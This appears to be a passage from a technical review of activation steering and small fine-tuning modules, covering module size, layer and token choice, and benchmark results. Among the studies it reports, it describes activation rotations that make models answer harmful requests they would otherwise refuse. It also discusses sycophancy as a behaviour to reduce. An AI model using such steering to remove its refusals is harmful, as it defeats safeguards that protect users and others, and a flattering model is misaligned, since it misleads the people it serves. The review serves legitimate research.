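The theory does not predict how large a module must be to approximate fine-tuning well enough. Researchers have tested this by training modules of different sizes on the same task. Most of these experiments measure task accuracy, such as the share of mathematics problems solved, rather than control of a behaviour such as flattery. A module large enough for school mathematics may be too small, or larger than necessary, for making replies more candid.

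### Six task benchmarks

Adila and colleagues trained modules on six tasks. BoolQ, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge test reading and commonsense reasoning, GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics, and ListOps requires computing the result of long nested list operations. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, tried five learning rates for each method, and averaged the small modules' accuracy over five runs.

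The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for the three smaller models. The averages are recalculated from the accuracies because a few of the printed differences contain arithmetic errors.

| Method | Share of the model trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.41–0.45% | −2.1 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Adapter after every layer, rank 8 | 0.04% | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
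| ReFT, rank 8 | 0.04% | −6.6 | −10.9 | −4.7 |
| JoLA | 0.007% | −5.9 | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| Adapter after every layer, rank 1 | 0.005% | −2.8 | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| One vector after every layer | 0.003% | −2.6 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| LoFiT | 0.003% | −6.3 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

LoRA led the adapter by 1.7 points on Qwen 3 4B, contrary to the abstract's claim that the adapter consistently outperforms LoRA. The adapter's lead on Gemma depends on one task, ListOps, where it scored 65.2% and LoRA scored 53.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across LoRA's runs. LoRA scored higher on four of the six tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA was about 1.6 points ahead on WinoGrande and the adapter was about 1.5 points ahead on ListOps.

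Module size explains little of the ranking. ReFT had as many parameters as the rank-8 adapter and also acted at every layer, yet it scored 4 to 10 points lower. One likely reason is that it acted on only a few tokens in each prompt.

Shrinking the adapter from rank 8 to rank 1 lowered average scores by 0.8 to 2.6 points. On Qwen, the whole loss came from ListOps, where accuracy fell from 74.0% to 63.6%. The rank-1 adapter did slightly better on the other five tasks. But ListOps doesn't always require a larger module. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank-1 adapter scored 68.5% on it, compared with 67.2% for full fine-tuning.

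Making the adapter larger did not help either. Adila and colleagues also trained a rank-64 version, with 0.34% of the model's parameters, on three tasks and three models. It beat the rank-8 version in only one of these nine comparisons, on WinoGrande with Qwen. On WinoGrande with Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 52.4%. In another test with four Qwen3 models, rank made little difference in those with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model performed worse and less consistently at higher ranks.

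Training the rank-64 adapter together with a LoRA, with separate output directions for each, gave little further improvement. The pair beat a rank-16 LoRA of similar total size in five of the nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points, and lost in three, once by 5 points.

Full fine-tuning is a questionable baseline for some of these tasks. It brought Qwen 3 4B to only 37.0% on GSM8K, although Morris and colleagues list an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at 76.0% before any training. The set-ups differ, but the gap is so large that training Qwen 3 4B to imitate GSM8K's sample solutions probably lowered its accuracy. Matching full fine-tuning on GSM8K therefore means matching a poor result. On WinoGrande, Gemma scored only 51.4% even after full fine-tuning, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

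A tiny module can fail for reasons other than its size. On WinoGrande with Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT and JoLA scored 48.7% and 50.3%, no better than guessing. A method that places one vector after every layer scored 86.6% with about as many parameters as LoFiT, 0.001% of the model.

The instruction-following test is closer to controlling behaviour because it compares whole replies. A rank-4 ReFT on four layers, with 0.004% as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, won 9.50% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and full fine-tuning won 11.49%. LoRA won 10.52% at rank 8 and 9.59% at rank 16. The standard errors are about half a percentage point, so most of the differences between the small modules could be due to chance.

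Adila and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The rank-8 adapter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.2% to 84.7%, and a LoRA with 13 times as many parameters raised it to 81.5%. The model had already been trained to reason, so it probably didn't learn most of its school mathematics in this run. Replies were limited to about 1,000 tokens, so much of the gain may come from finishing within that limit or giving the answer in the required format.

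### Thirteen parameters for school mathematics

Morris and colleagues trained much smaller modules with TinyLoRA, which learns a few coefficients that combine fixed random matrices. Using reinforcement learning, they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters, which occupy 26 bytes. Training 120 parameters raised accuracy to 95%, and training a single parameter improved on the original 76% by about 4 points.

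Training on example solutions gained only one point from the same increase in size, reaching 84% with 120 parameters. It worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

The size of the main gain is uncertain because the paper reports two different scores for the same model before training. In its table of harder benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The 88.2% comes from an earlier study, which may have used different prompts or settings.

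The harder benchmarks are more informative, since the models had more room to improve. Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems and tested on six sets, from GSM8K to competition mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy in percent:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 or 16 | 37.1 | 50.1 | not tested |
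| 196 or 252 | 45.0 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 or 504 | 46.1 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 or 129,024 | 46.9 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

The 7B instruct model achieved 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning with 13 parameters, and the 3B model achieved 29% with 16. Increasing the number of parameters from about 400 to 100,000 improved each model by less than one point. The mathematics model needed more parameters, and its average rose by 9 points between 196 and 392. The first and last rows come from the earlier study, so the 66% and 29% are approximate.

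Larger models generally needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best result. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need to train only a handful for many tasks. This extrapolates far beyond the model sizes they tested.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. This may be because Qwen's original training included similar problems, leaving less to learn through the module.

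### Did the model learn mathematics or a style?

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, enough for 26 letters of plain text. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style. For example, it may have learned to write longer solutions, which tends to improve accuracy in mathematics. Replies grew longer during training, particularly with larger modules, but no experiment isolated the effect of length.

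*How Low Can You Go*, an independent study by Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), offers another explanation. They trained TinyLoRA modules on ten models and measured accuracy with both greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unlikely token can turn an otherwise correct solution into a wrong one.

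The table shows the effect of 16 parameters trained by reinforcement learning on the MATH problem set:

| Model and test | Sampled, before | Gain | Greedy, before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 64.9% | +14.8 | 88.0% | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 43.5% | +14.8 | 64.0% | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 46.4% | +19.6 | 68.8% | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 44.9% | +14.5 | 64.2% | +4.1 |

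In the first row, nearly all of the gain disappears under greedy decoding. The untrained model's most likely solution was usually right, and training the module mainly made the model produce that solution more consistently when sampling. This required neither new knowledge nor a new way of reasoning. In the third row, most of the gain remains under greedy decoding, so consistency alone doesn't explain it, but it could still come from format or length.

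The two ways of measuring might also explain why the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has two scores on GSM8K, if one evaluation used sampling and the other did not.

Kulkarni and colleagues found much smaller gains on the instruct models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even an ordinary LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH-500, whereas Morris and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points from full fine-tuning. Because the gains depend so much on the set-up, they are weak evidence that a module needs any particular number of parameters.

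On the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, modules with up to four parameters raised scores by at most 1.9 points. This may be because a tiny module can only bring out knowledge a model already has, and these models lacked it. But the models also solved just 1% to 3% of the training problems, so reinforcement learning had few correct answers to learn from. In 90% to 97% of cases, all four attempts at a problem received the same reward, which gives GRPO no gradient.

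Even on Qwen2.5-7B, larger modules improved accuracy considerably more. Sampled accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 6.9 points with 4 parameters, by 16.9 with 256, and by 28.5 with a LoRA of 81 million parameters. The knowledge may already have been in the model, but training only a few parameters was not enough to elicit most of it.

Part of this apparent limit comes from the training method. With so few parameters, a developer can search for good values without computing gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation:

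1. Choose values for the parameters and let the model attempt 256 problems with them.
2. Record the share it solves.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts this share, with its uncertainty, for values not yet tried.
4. Use the predictions to choose the next values, and repeat.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the search gained 10.3 points on MATH-500 with four parameters, compared with 6.9 for GRPO using the same random matrices. With two parameters, the gains were 7.1 and 2.2 points. GRPO had therefore not found the best values for these modules. The search no longer had a general advantage at eight parameters, and it did worse than GRPO at 64 and above, where there are too many combinations of values to try.

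### A robot that carries objects higher

In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) trained TinyLoRA modules with 8 to 384 parameters on OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. They wanted the robot to carry objects higher while still completing its tasks, so the study measures both the change in behaviour and its side effects.

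Tcheng and Zhu ran the experiments in a simulator with ten tabletop tasks. They trained on two, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting a bowl on a plate, and used the other eight to test whether the robot kept its abilities. The reward was the gripper's average height while it carried the bowl, weighted by horizontal movement so that the robot could not earn reward by holding the bowl still in the air. They applied a penalty when success on the training tasks fell below 90%.

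They used two optimisers, GRPO and CMA-ES. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that tries random variations of the parameters, moves towards the best ones and adjusts how widely it searches in each direction.

Neither of the untrained baselines worked. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the carrying height by about 2 mm. Fixing the activations of 20 neurons associated with "up" at 10 lowered the carrying height by about 7 mm and cut success on the eight other tasks from 96% to 63%. When the activations were fixed at 20, the robot almost never completed a task. Both baselines are weak, since one adds only a single word and the other uses neurons chosen for their link to a word instead of their effect on height. The study did not test a trained steering vector.

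With 256 parameters, both optimisers changed the behaviour strongly:

| Measure | Unmodified | CMA-ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra height, bowl on cabinet | – | 120 mm | 85 mm |
| Extra height, bowl on plate | – | 135 mm | 44 mm |
| Success on the two training tasks | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Extra height on an untrained task, bowl on stove | – | 74 mm | 55 mm |
| Success on that task | 100% | 80% | 98% |
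| Average success on all eight untrained tasks | 96% | 24% | 54% |

Across all eight untrained tasks, the robot lost three quarters of its success rate with CMA-ES and almost half with GRPO. The stove task alone would have understated this loss. The training penalty did nothing to prevent it, because the penalty counted only failures on the two training tasks.

A module of 256 numbers can do this much damage because the numbers control changes throughout the model, which in this study meant three weight matrices in each of 32 layers. Training fewer parameters leaves fewer possible updates to choose from, but the chosen update can still be large.

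Scaling the update down recovered much of the lost success on the untrained tasks without retraining. At full strength, the GRPO module raised the carrying height by an average of 65 mm over the two training tasks. At a steering factor of 0.6, the module raised the height by 32 mm, and success on the untrained tasks returned to 93%.

This makes it possible to compare sizes fairly. Tcheng and Zhu scaled each module until success on the untrained tasks was 90%, then measured the extra height on the training tasks. One unit in the table is about 22 mm:

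| Trained parameters | CMA-ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 96 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 256 | 0.45 | 1.65 |
| 384 | 0.42 | 1.26 |

At full strength, the CMA-ES module with 256 parameters had the largest effect of all, but it did worse than the 96-parameter module when the two were compared at equal success on the untrained tasks. GRPO benefited more from additional parameters, although its results also declined from 256 to 384 parameters.

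The same difference appeared when they compared updates of equal size, measured over all the changed weights. Doubling the number of parameters then raised the effect on height by about 43% with GRPO and 17% with CMA-ES. A larger module allows updates in more directions, some of which affect height more for the same change in the weights. CMA-ES only ranks random variations, and the ranking provides less information about which direction to take as the number of parameters grows.

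Each module was trained only once, so the irregularities in the table may be due to chance. CMA-ES used 2.4 to 4.8 times as many practice episodes, and the two optimisers did not have exactly the same objective. The large loss on untrained tasks is more certain, since it appeared with both optimisers at nearly every size.

### Artistic style in an image generator

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, tested control of artistic style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. Their module turns the text prompt into a short list of k numbers, v, and uses this list to change the features h̃ inside the network:

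Δ = s · f(t) · (γ(v) ⊙ h̃ + β(v))

Here, s is the steering factor, γ(v) rescales the features, and β(v) shifts them. The term f(t) keeps the change small in the early steps, when the image's layout forms. With k = 64, the module has 2.92 million parameters, or 0.34% of the main network.

Wu and Summa found no significant gain beyond k = 16, which takes 0.88 million parameters, or 0.10%. They compared the k = 16 version with a rank-4 LoRA of 0.80 million parameters, trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps.

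To compare the two fairly, they used settings that preserved about the same amount of image content. They measured content by how similar an image was to the one the unmodified model would have produced, and style by how much closer it had moved to a set of reference pictures. Both measures use CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors.

| Content kept, module / LoRA | Style shift, module | Style shift, LoRA | Module's advantage |
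|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 / 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
| 0.931 / 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
| 0.867 / 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

The 80% figure somewhat overstates the module's advantage, because the module also kept less of the content in that row. The advantage is smaller in the other two rows, which are close matches. The module's effect grew steadily with the steering factor, while LoRA's style shift began to fall at high strengths.

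Wu and Summa's module and this LoRA are nearly the same size, so something else must explain the difference. The module adapts to the prompt and acts mainly in the late steps, while the LoRA had no such timing. Wu and Summa report that removing the timing from their module damaged content at high strengths, so the timing probably accounts for part of the module's advantage.

A ControlNet, which adds a trained branch to the network, did worse despite being much larger, with 361 million parameters. At a style shift of 0.045, it kept 0.59 of the content on the same measure, compared with 0.867 for the small module. All these results come from automatic measures, with no human judgements of the images.

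### What parameter count predicts

Experiments on language behaviour also show gains levelling off at low rank. *HeadEdit* (2026) changes behaviour through the matrix that converts a model's final activations into token scores. Across three models and three behavioural tasks, ranks 1 and 2 helped, and rank 4 or 8 gave most of the improvement. Results at a fixed rank also depended on the steering factor, so comparing ranks at only one steering factor could misrepresent how much rank matters.

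*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for controlling sentiment and toxicity. Increasing the number of added parameters by 220% improved performance by 3.2% on sentiment and 3.5% on toxicity. The model tested had only 70 million parameters, so gains may level off at a different point in larger models.

Which parameters a developer trains can matter more than how many. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) first fix a steering direction for each layer, then train only how far to move the activations along it at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes 131,104 trained parameters, half as many as a rank-1 DiReFT at every layer. Across 11 tasks, such as refusing toxic requests and avoiding repetition, the method matched or exceeded rank-1 versions of ReFT and LoRA when each had ten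 example replies. However, it also used 50 to 200 labelled prompts per task to find the directions, so it had more information. On several tasks, even random directions worked to some extent, so learning when to intervene was sometimes enough.

A module's parameter count determines how much storage it needs. The rough minimum needed to learn a task varies widely with the task, the model and the training method. Thirteen parameters can be enough when the model already solves many of the problems and the reward is clear, but in other cases a LoRA with 81 million parameters can perform much better than a module with 256. Once a module is large enough, its design, position and training usually matter more than additional parameters.

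A module with few parameters can still cause side effects. The robot lost most of its other abilities through just 256 numbers, and a smaller steering factor restored most of them with the same number of parameters. None of these experiments varied the size of a module trained to reduce flattery. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, a vector of 4,096 numbers at one layer strongly affected traits including sycophancy. A developer could therefore start at that size and switch to a larger module only if it reduces flattery further at the same level of side effects.

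## Experiments on where and when to intervene

After choosing a module's size, a developer must choose a layer, a point inside that layer and the tokens to act on. The evidence is clearest for the choice of tokens, because Bao and colleagues trained the same kind of vector for eleven sets of token positions, while studies of layers tend to change several things at once.

### How a change to the prompt reaches the reply

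A steering vector usually acts on every token in the prompt and the reply. Bao and colleagues also trained vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens. Such a vector can still affect the whole reply through the keys and values that the model computes for those tokens. Every attention sublayer computes a key for each token, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is what they copy from it. Neither changes once the model has read the token, so the software stores both and reuses them.

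If a developer adds a vector to the residual stream at one prompt token after layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, layers 11 to 26 compute that token's keys and values from the changed stream, and every token of the reply can attend to them. Changing the last prompt token also affects the reply more directly, because the model predicts the first token of the reply from the last prompt token's final activation.

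In attention, values seem to matter more than keys. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that control refusal. Freezing the attention scores, so that steering could no longer change where the model attends, reduced performance by only 8.83% across three model families. The vectors therefore worked mainly by changing what attention copies.

Steering every token can still disrupt the model's attention. Bao and colleagues examined layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B for one concept and one instruction. When a vector was applied to every token, three of the eight attention heads almost stopped attending to the instruction and attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. When a vector was applied to four prompt tokens, attention stayed close to normal. If the result for refusal also holds here, the disrupted attention is mostly a side effect,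 but a single example is weak evidence.

### First tokens, last tokens or both

To compare positions, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for ten AxBench concepts on example responses, learning the factor and direction together. The prompts were short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens. The table gives the overall score, from 0 to 2:

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
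|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, including the reply | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First two | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Last two | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| One at each end | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| First four | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Two at each end | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First eight | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Last eight | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
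| Four at each end | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept scores (1.12, 1.41 and 1.58, compared with 0.97, 1.17 and 1.27 for steering every token). But its overall scores were among the lowest, because the replies were less relevant to the question. Adding a vector to all the user's words probably obscures what the user asked.

Intervening on two tokens at each end of the prompt worked best on all three models. Bao and colleagues hypothesize that changing the first tokens does little damage but also has little effect on the reply, because those tokens carry only formatting. Changing the last tokens, which come immediately before the reply, would affect it strongly but reduce its quality more. Using both ends would then combine a strong effect with limited damage. They did not test this explanation separately.

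The layout of Gemma's prompts makes the hypothesis plausible. Every prompt starts with two tokens that mark the beginning of the text and of the user's turn, and ends with two more, the word "model" and a line break. Because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the first two have the same activations in every prompt, so a vector added there changes the stored keys and values in the same way each time. The last two can attend to the user's message, so the effect of a vector added there can depend on the message's content.

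The lead over one or four tokens at each end is 0.01 to 0.06, which is small with only ten concepts. Each score is also the best from a grid of training settings, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. The evidence for using both ends is stronger on Gemma-2-9B, where the advantage appears at every number of tokens, than on Gemma-2-2B, where using only the last two or four tokens did about as well.

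Vectors trained for use on every token and vectors trained for use on four tokens had cosine similarities below 0.25 for the same concepts, so their directions were largely different. A developer therefore can't simply take an every-token vector and apply it to four tokens.

### Results on more concepts

Bao and colleagues then compared the best prompt-only setting, two tokens at each end, with every-token steering on 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen:

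| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, example responses | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Four prompt tokens, example responses | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Every token, preference pairs | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Four prompt tokens, preference pairs | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

Prompt-only steering led in all six comparisons, though only narrowly on Gemma. Judging by the spread between concepts, its lead on Gemma was at most about one and a half standard errors, compared with about two and a half on Qwen. Despite leading on average, prompt-only vectors trained on example responses scored zero on Gemma-2-2B for several concepts, most of them about code, such as HTML markup and the markers that end a comment.

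### Mathematics and prompts of about 1,000 tokens

The difference in side effects is much larger. Bao and colleagues tested vectors for 50 concepts on tinyGSM8K and tinyMMLU, short versions of the two benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in percent for vectors trained on example responses, including every-token vectors at half their trained factor:

| Test and model | Unmodified | Every token | Every token, half strength | Four prompt tokens |
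|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyGSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 79.0 | 10.7 | 33.6 | 50.5 |
| tinyGSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 93.0 | 8.6 | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| tinyGSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0 | 6.6 | 82.0 | 78.2 |
| tinyMMLU, Gemma-2-2B | 54.0 | 41.5 | 50.8 | 52.9 |
| tinyMMLU, Gemma-2-9B | 74.0 | 54.2 | 71.4 | 55.4 |
| tinyMMLU, Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0 | 41.1 | 62.7 | 58.4 |

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the format of the answer. A vector for a programming concept can make the model write a correct program instead of stating the answer, which is marked wrong on tinyGSM8K. On multiple-choice questions, restricting the vector to four tokens barely helped Gemma-2-9B.

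The mathematics prompts contain five worked examples and run to about 1,000 tokens, so they also test whether a change to four tokens survives a long context. Bao and colleagues scored the same solutions for the concept and for relevance to the question, again from 0 to 2:

| Model | Concept, every token | Concept, four tokens | Relevance, every token | Relevance, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
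| Gemma-2-2B | 1.18 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.51 | 1.32 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.91 |

On the Gemma models, prompt-only vectors preserved more accuracy partly because they had much less effect. Their overall scores were 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for steering every token. Qwen provides a fairer comparison because the concept was equally strong in both cases. Accuracy was 78.2% when four tokens were steered and 6.6% when every token was, with overall scores of 1.04 and 0.75. This is the strongest evidence that steering fewer tokens reduces side effects without weakening the intended effect.

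Bao and colleagues attribute Qwen's better result to its size and ability, but Qwen also belongs to a different model family, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The worked examples may matter as well as the length, since they give the model a pattern to copy. Each of these prompts contains a single request, so the study did not test whether the effect lasts through a conversation or whether the developer would have to steer the ends of each new message.

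### Instructions that forbid the concept

Every-token steering has a clear advantage when the user works against it. Bao and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test instructions so that they asked for the same thing but forbade the concept. An instruction to list places to visit in November, for instance, now excluded any reference to night. These are the overall scores, with vectors trained on example responses:

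| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.590 | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| Every token, 80% strength | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.665 |
| Every token, half strength | 0.095 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Four prompt tokens | 0.427 | 0.582 | 0.707 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

An every-token vector is applied again at each new token, while a prompt-only vector acts only through the stored prompt, where the model can also still attend to the user's prohibition. This may explain the difference, although no experiment isolated the effect. Training on preference pairs made every-token vectors even more resistant, raising the score on Gemma-2-2B to 0.737.

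Half-strength vectors kept more accuracy than prompt-only ones on both larger models, but they gave almost no resistance to a prohibition. At 80% strength, Gemma-2-9B scored 32.4% on tinyGSM8K and 0.328 on the prohibition test, both worse than with prompt-only steering. On these two measures together, weakening the vector therefore works less well than steering fewer tokens. The comparison is incomplete because Bao and colleagues did not report how half-strength vectors perform on ordinary instructions. A weaker vector applied to every token might be good enough for a developer who faces no hostile users.

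These experiments did not test flattery. The choice there would depend on whether users are likely to demand praise, because a candour vector that acts on every token should work better against instructions such as "only say nice things about my poem".

### Choosing layers where two classes separate

Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, near the middle in the two larger ones, because earlier studies had found that steering usually works best there. Several researchers have tried to find suitable layers from the activations themselves. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, do this for refusal, using activations from harmful and harmless requests:

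1. Compute a difference-in-means vector at every layer.
2. Keep the vector that is most similar, on average, to those from the other layers.
3. At each layer, measure how far the average activation of each class points along this common direction.
4. Steer only the layers where one average is positive and the other negative.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the two classes overlap near zero in the early layers, separate clearly in the middle layers, and are still separate but less clearly so towards the end.

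At the chosen layers, the method rotates the activation instead of adding a vector. It defines a plane from the common direction and a second direction perpendicular to it, then rotates the activation's component in this plane by an angle θ. This leaves the activation's length unchanged.

Dang and Ngo compared their rule with other choices of layer, using the same rotation throughout. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the steered model answered, according to one classifier:

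| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| First half | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| All layers | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Layers with opposite signs | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |

The rule clearly found layers that work with this rotation. The size of its lead is less certain, because Dang and Ngo chose the angle that worked best for their own rule and reused it for the other choices of layers. An angle that suits some layers may be far too strong when applied to all of them. This seems to have happened with all-layer steering on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A second classifier, which tends to flag broken text as unsafe, gave it a score of 98.1%, so many of the replies were probably incoherent. The comparison does not measure text quality or general ability for each choice of layers, or test steering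 at only one layer.

### Did preserving length help?

Dang and Ngo attribute part of their success to preserving length, which they claim an older rotation method, angular steering, fails to do. Their proof shows that the older formula can change an activation when θ is zero, but not that it changes the activation's length. Suppose the part of an activation in the rotation plane has coordinates (3, 4), and θ is 90°. The older formula moves it to (0, 5) and the new one moves it to (−4, 3). Both results have length 5, as they would for any other θ.

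The difference is that the older formula sends every activation to the same angle, while the new one turns each activation by the same amount and so preserves the differences between their angles. When Dang and Ngo used the older formula on their selected layers, the share of requests answered was at most 2.9%. But they again used the angle tuned for the new formula, and the same number of degrees sets a final angle in the older formula and an amount of rotation in the new one. The comparison therefore gives no evidence about length, and little about which formula is better.

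A fairer comparison lets each method use its own best angle. An adaptive version of the older method acts at every layer, but only on activations that already point towards the chosen direction. On five of eight models, its success rate was within three percentage points of selective steering's, but its side effects were sometimes much worse. Gemma-2-2B, which normally solves 70% of tinyGSM8K, solved 8% with the adaptive method and 69% with selective steering. Choosing layers may have protected the model's abilities, but selective steering also uses a different formula.

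### Separation is an unreliable guide

Other experiments cast doubt on class separation as a general rule for choosing layers. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing one, two or three layers for difference-in-means vectors, using six personality traits and five models. One rule picks the layers where the distance between the two classes is largest relative to the spread within them. Choosing layers at random did better than this rule in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, though in one of those the difference was only a hundredth of a point. The rule differs from selective steering's search for opposite signs, so this finding qualifies the selective steering result without contradicting it.

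Nguyen and colleagues instead propose favouring layers where the differences between paired examples are widely spread. Their rule won seven comparisons, lost seven and tied one against LayerNavigator, an earlier rule that combines class separation with the consistency of the differences. A variant that ignores the length of each difference won ten and lost four, with its largest gains on one model, Qwen2.5-3B. This result casts some doubt on their argument that length carries important information which earlier rules discard.

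The best layer to steer may differ from prompt to prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) steered two models towards 13 behaviours, one layer at a time, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the wanted answer rose with the steering factor. Choosing the best layer for each input in hindsight made this slope 55% steeper on Llama-2-7B and 86% steeper on Qwen-1.5-14B than using the best fixed layer. These figures overstate the achievable gain, since the best of 32 or 40 noisy results looks good partly by luck.

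Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt. On new prompts, it raised the average slope from 1.26 to 1.50 on Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 on Qwen. Replacing the difference-in-means vector with one that the L2S method predicts for each input made a larger difference, raising the slope to 2.10 on Llama and 1.89 on Qwen at a fixed layer. Adding the layer predictor to L2S raised the slopes to 2.36 and 2.07.

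### The point inside a layer

The point within a layer where a fixed vector is added should matter little. If it is added at the end of the layer instead of at the attention output, the only difference is that the layer's MLP does not receive it as input. Bao and colleagues state that attention outputs are generally a less effective place to intervene than the residual stream, but they did not test this.

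The point matters more for modules that compute their change from what they read, but Adila and colleagues' accuracy results don't isolate its effect.

### One layer, selected layers or every layer

Heyman and Vandeputte found that constant vectors worked far better when applied at every layer than at a single layer. Dang and Ngo, however, got better results from selected layers than from all layers. The two results are compatible because Heyman and Vandeputte jointly trained a separate vector for each layer and adjusted the overall strength, so training could keep a vector small wherever it didn't help. When Dang and Ngo intervened at every layer, they applied one untrained rotation at full strength throughout.

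Intervening at more layers also makes the total intervention stronger, unless the researcher reduces the strength at each layer. Nguyen and colleagues kept the factor at 1 for each layer, so steering three layers added three full vectors. With layers chosen by LayerNavigator, the average probability of the wanted answer on the smallest Llama model was 73.8% with one layer, 81.4% with two and 75.1% with three. The drop at three could mean that the third layer was a poor choice or that the total intervention was too strong. Gadgil and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best for difference-in-means vectors but one worked best for L2S.

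The best choice of tokens may also depend on the number of layers. ReFT did poorly in Adila and colleagues' tests when it acted on a few tokens at every layer. Bao and colleagues found an advantage in steering only a few tokens, but they used a vector at one layer and had the model mention a concept instead of solving a task. None of these studies varied tokens and layers together while holding the training method and the level of side effects constant, so the best position may differ between kinds of module.

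## Benchmarks that score all methods on the same behaviours

Most of the experiments so far compare a few methods on tasks the researchers chose themselves. A shared benchmark tests many methods on the same models and behaviours, with the same judge, so a difference in score is more likely to come from the method. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that many later studies of steering use.

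### How AxBench scores a method

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. It covers four settings, two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per setting. It provides 72 example replies that include a concept and 72 ordinary replies that the unmodified model wrote to other instructions. A difference-in-means vector needs both sets, while LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning learn only from the replies that include the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model turns the concept into an instruction, which goes before the user's request.

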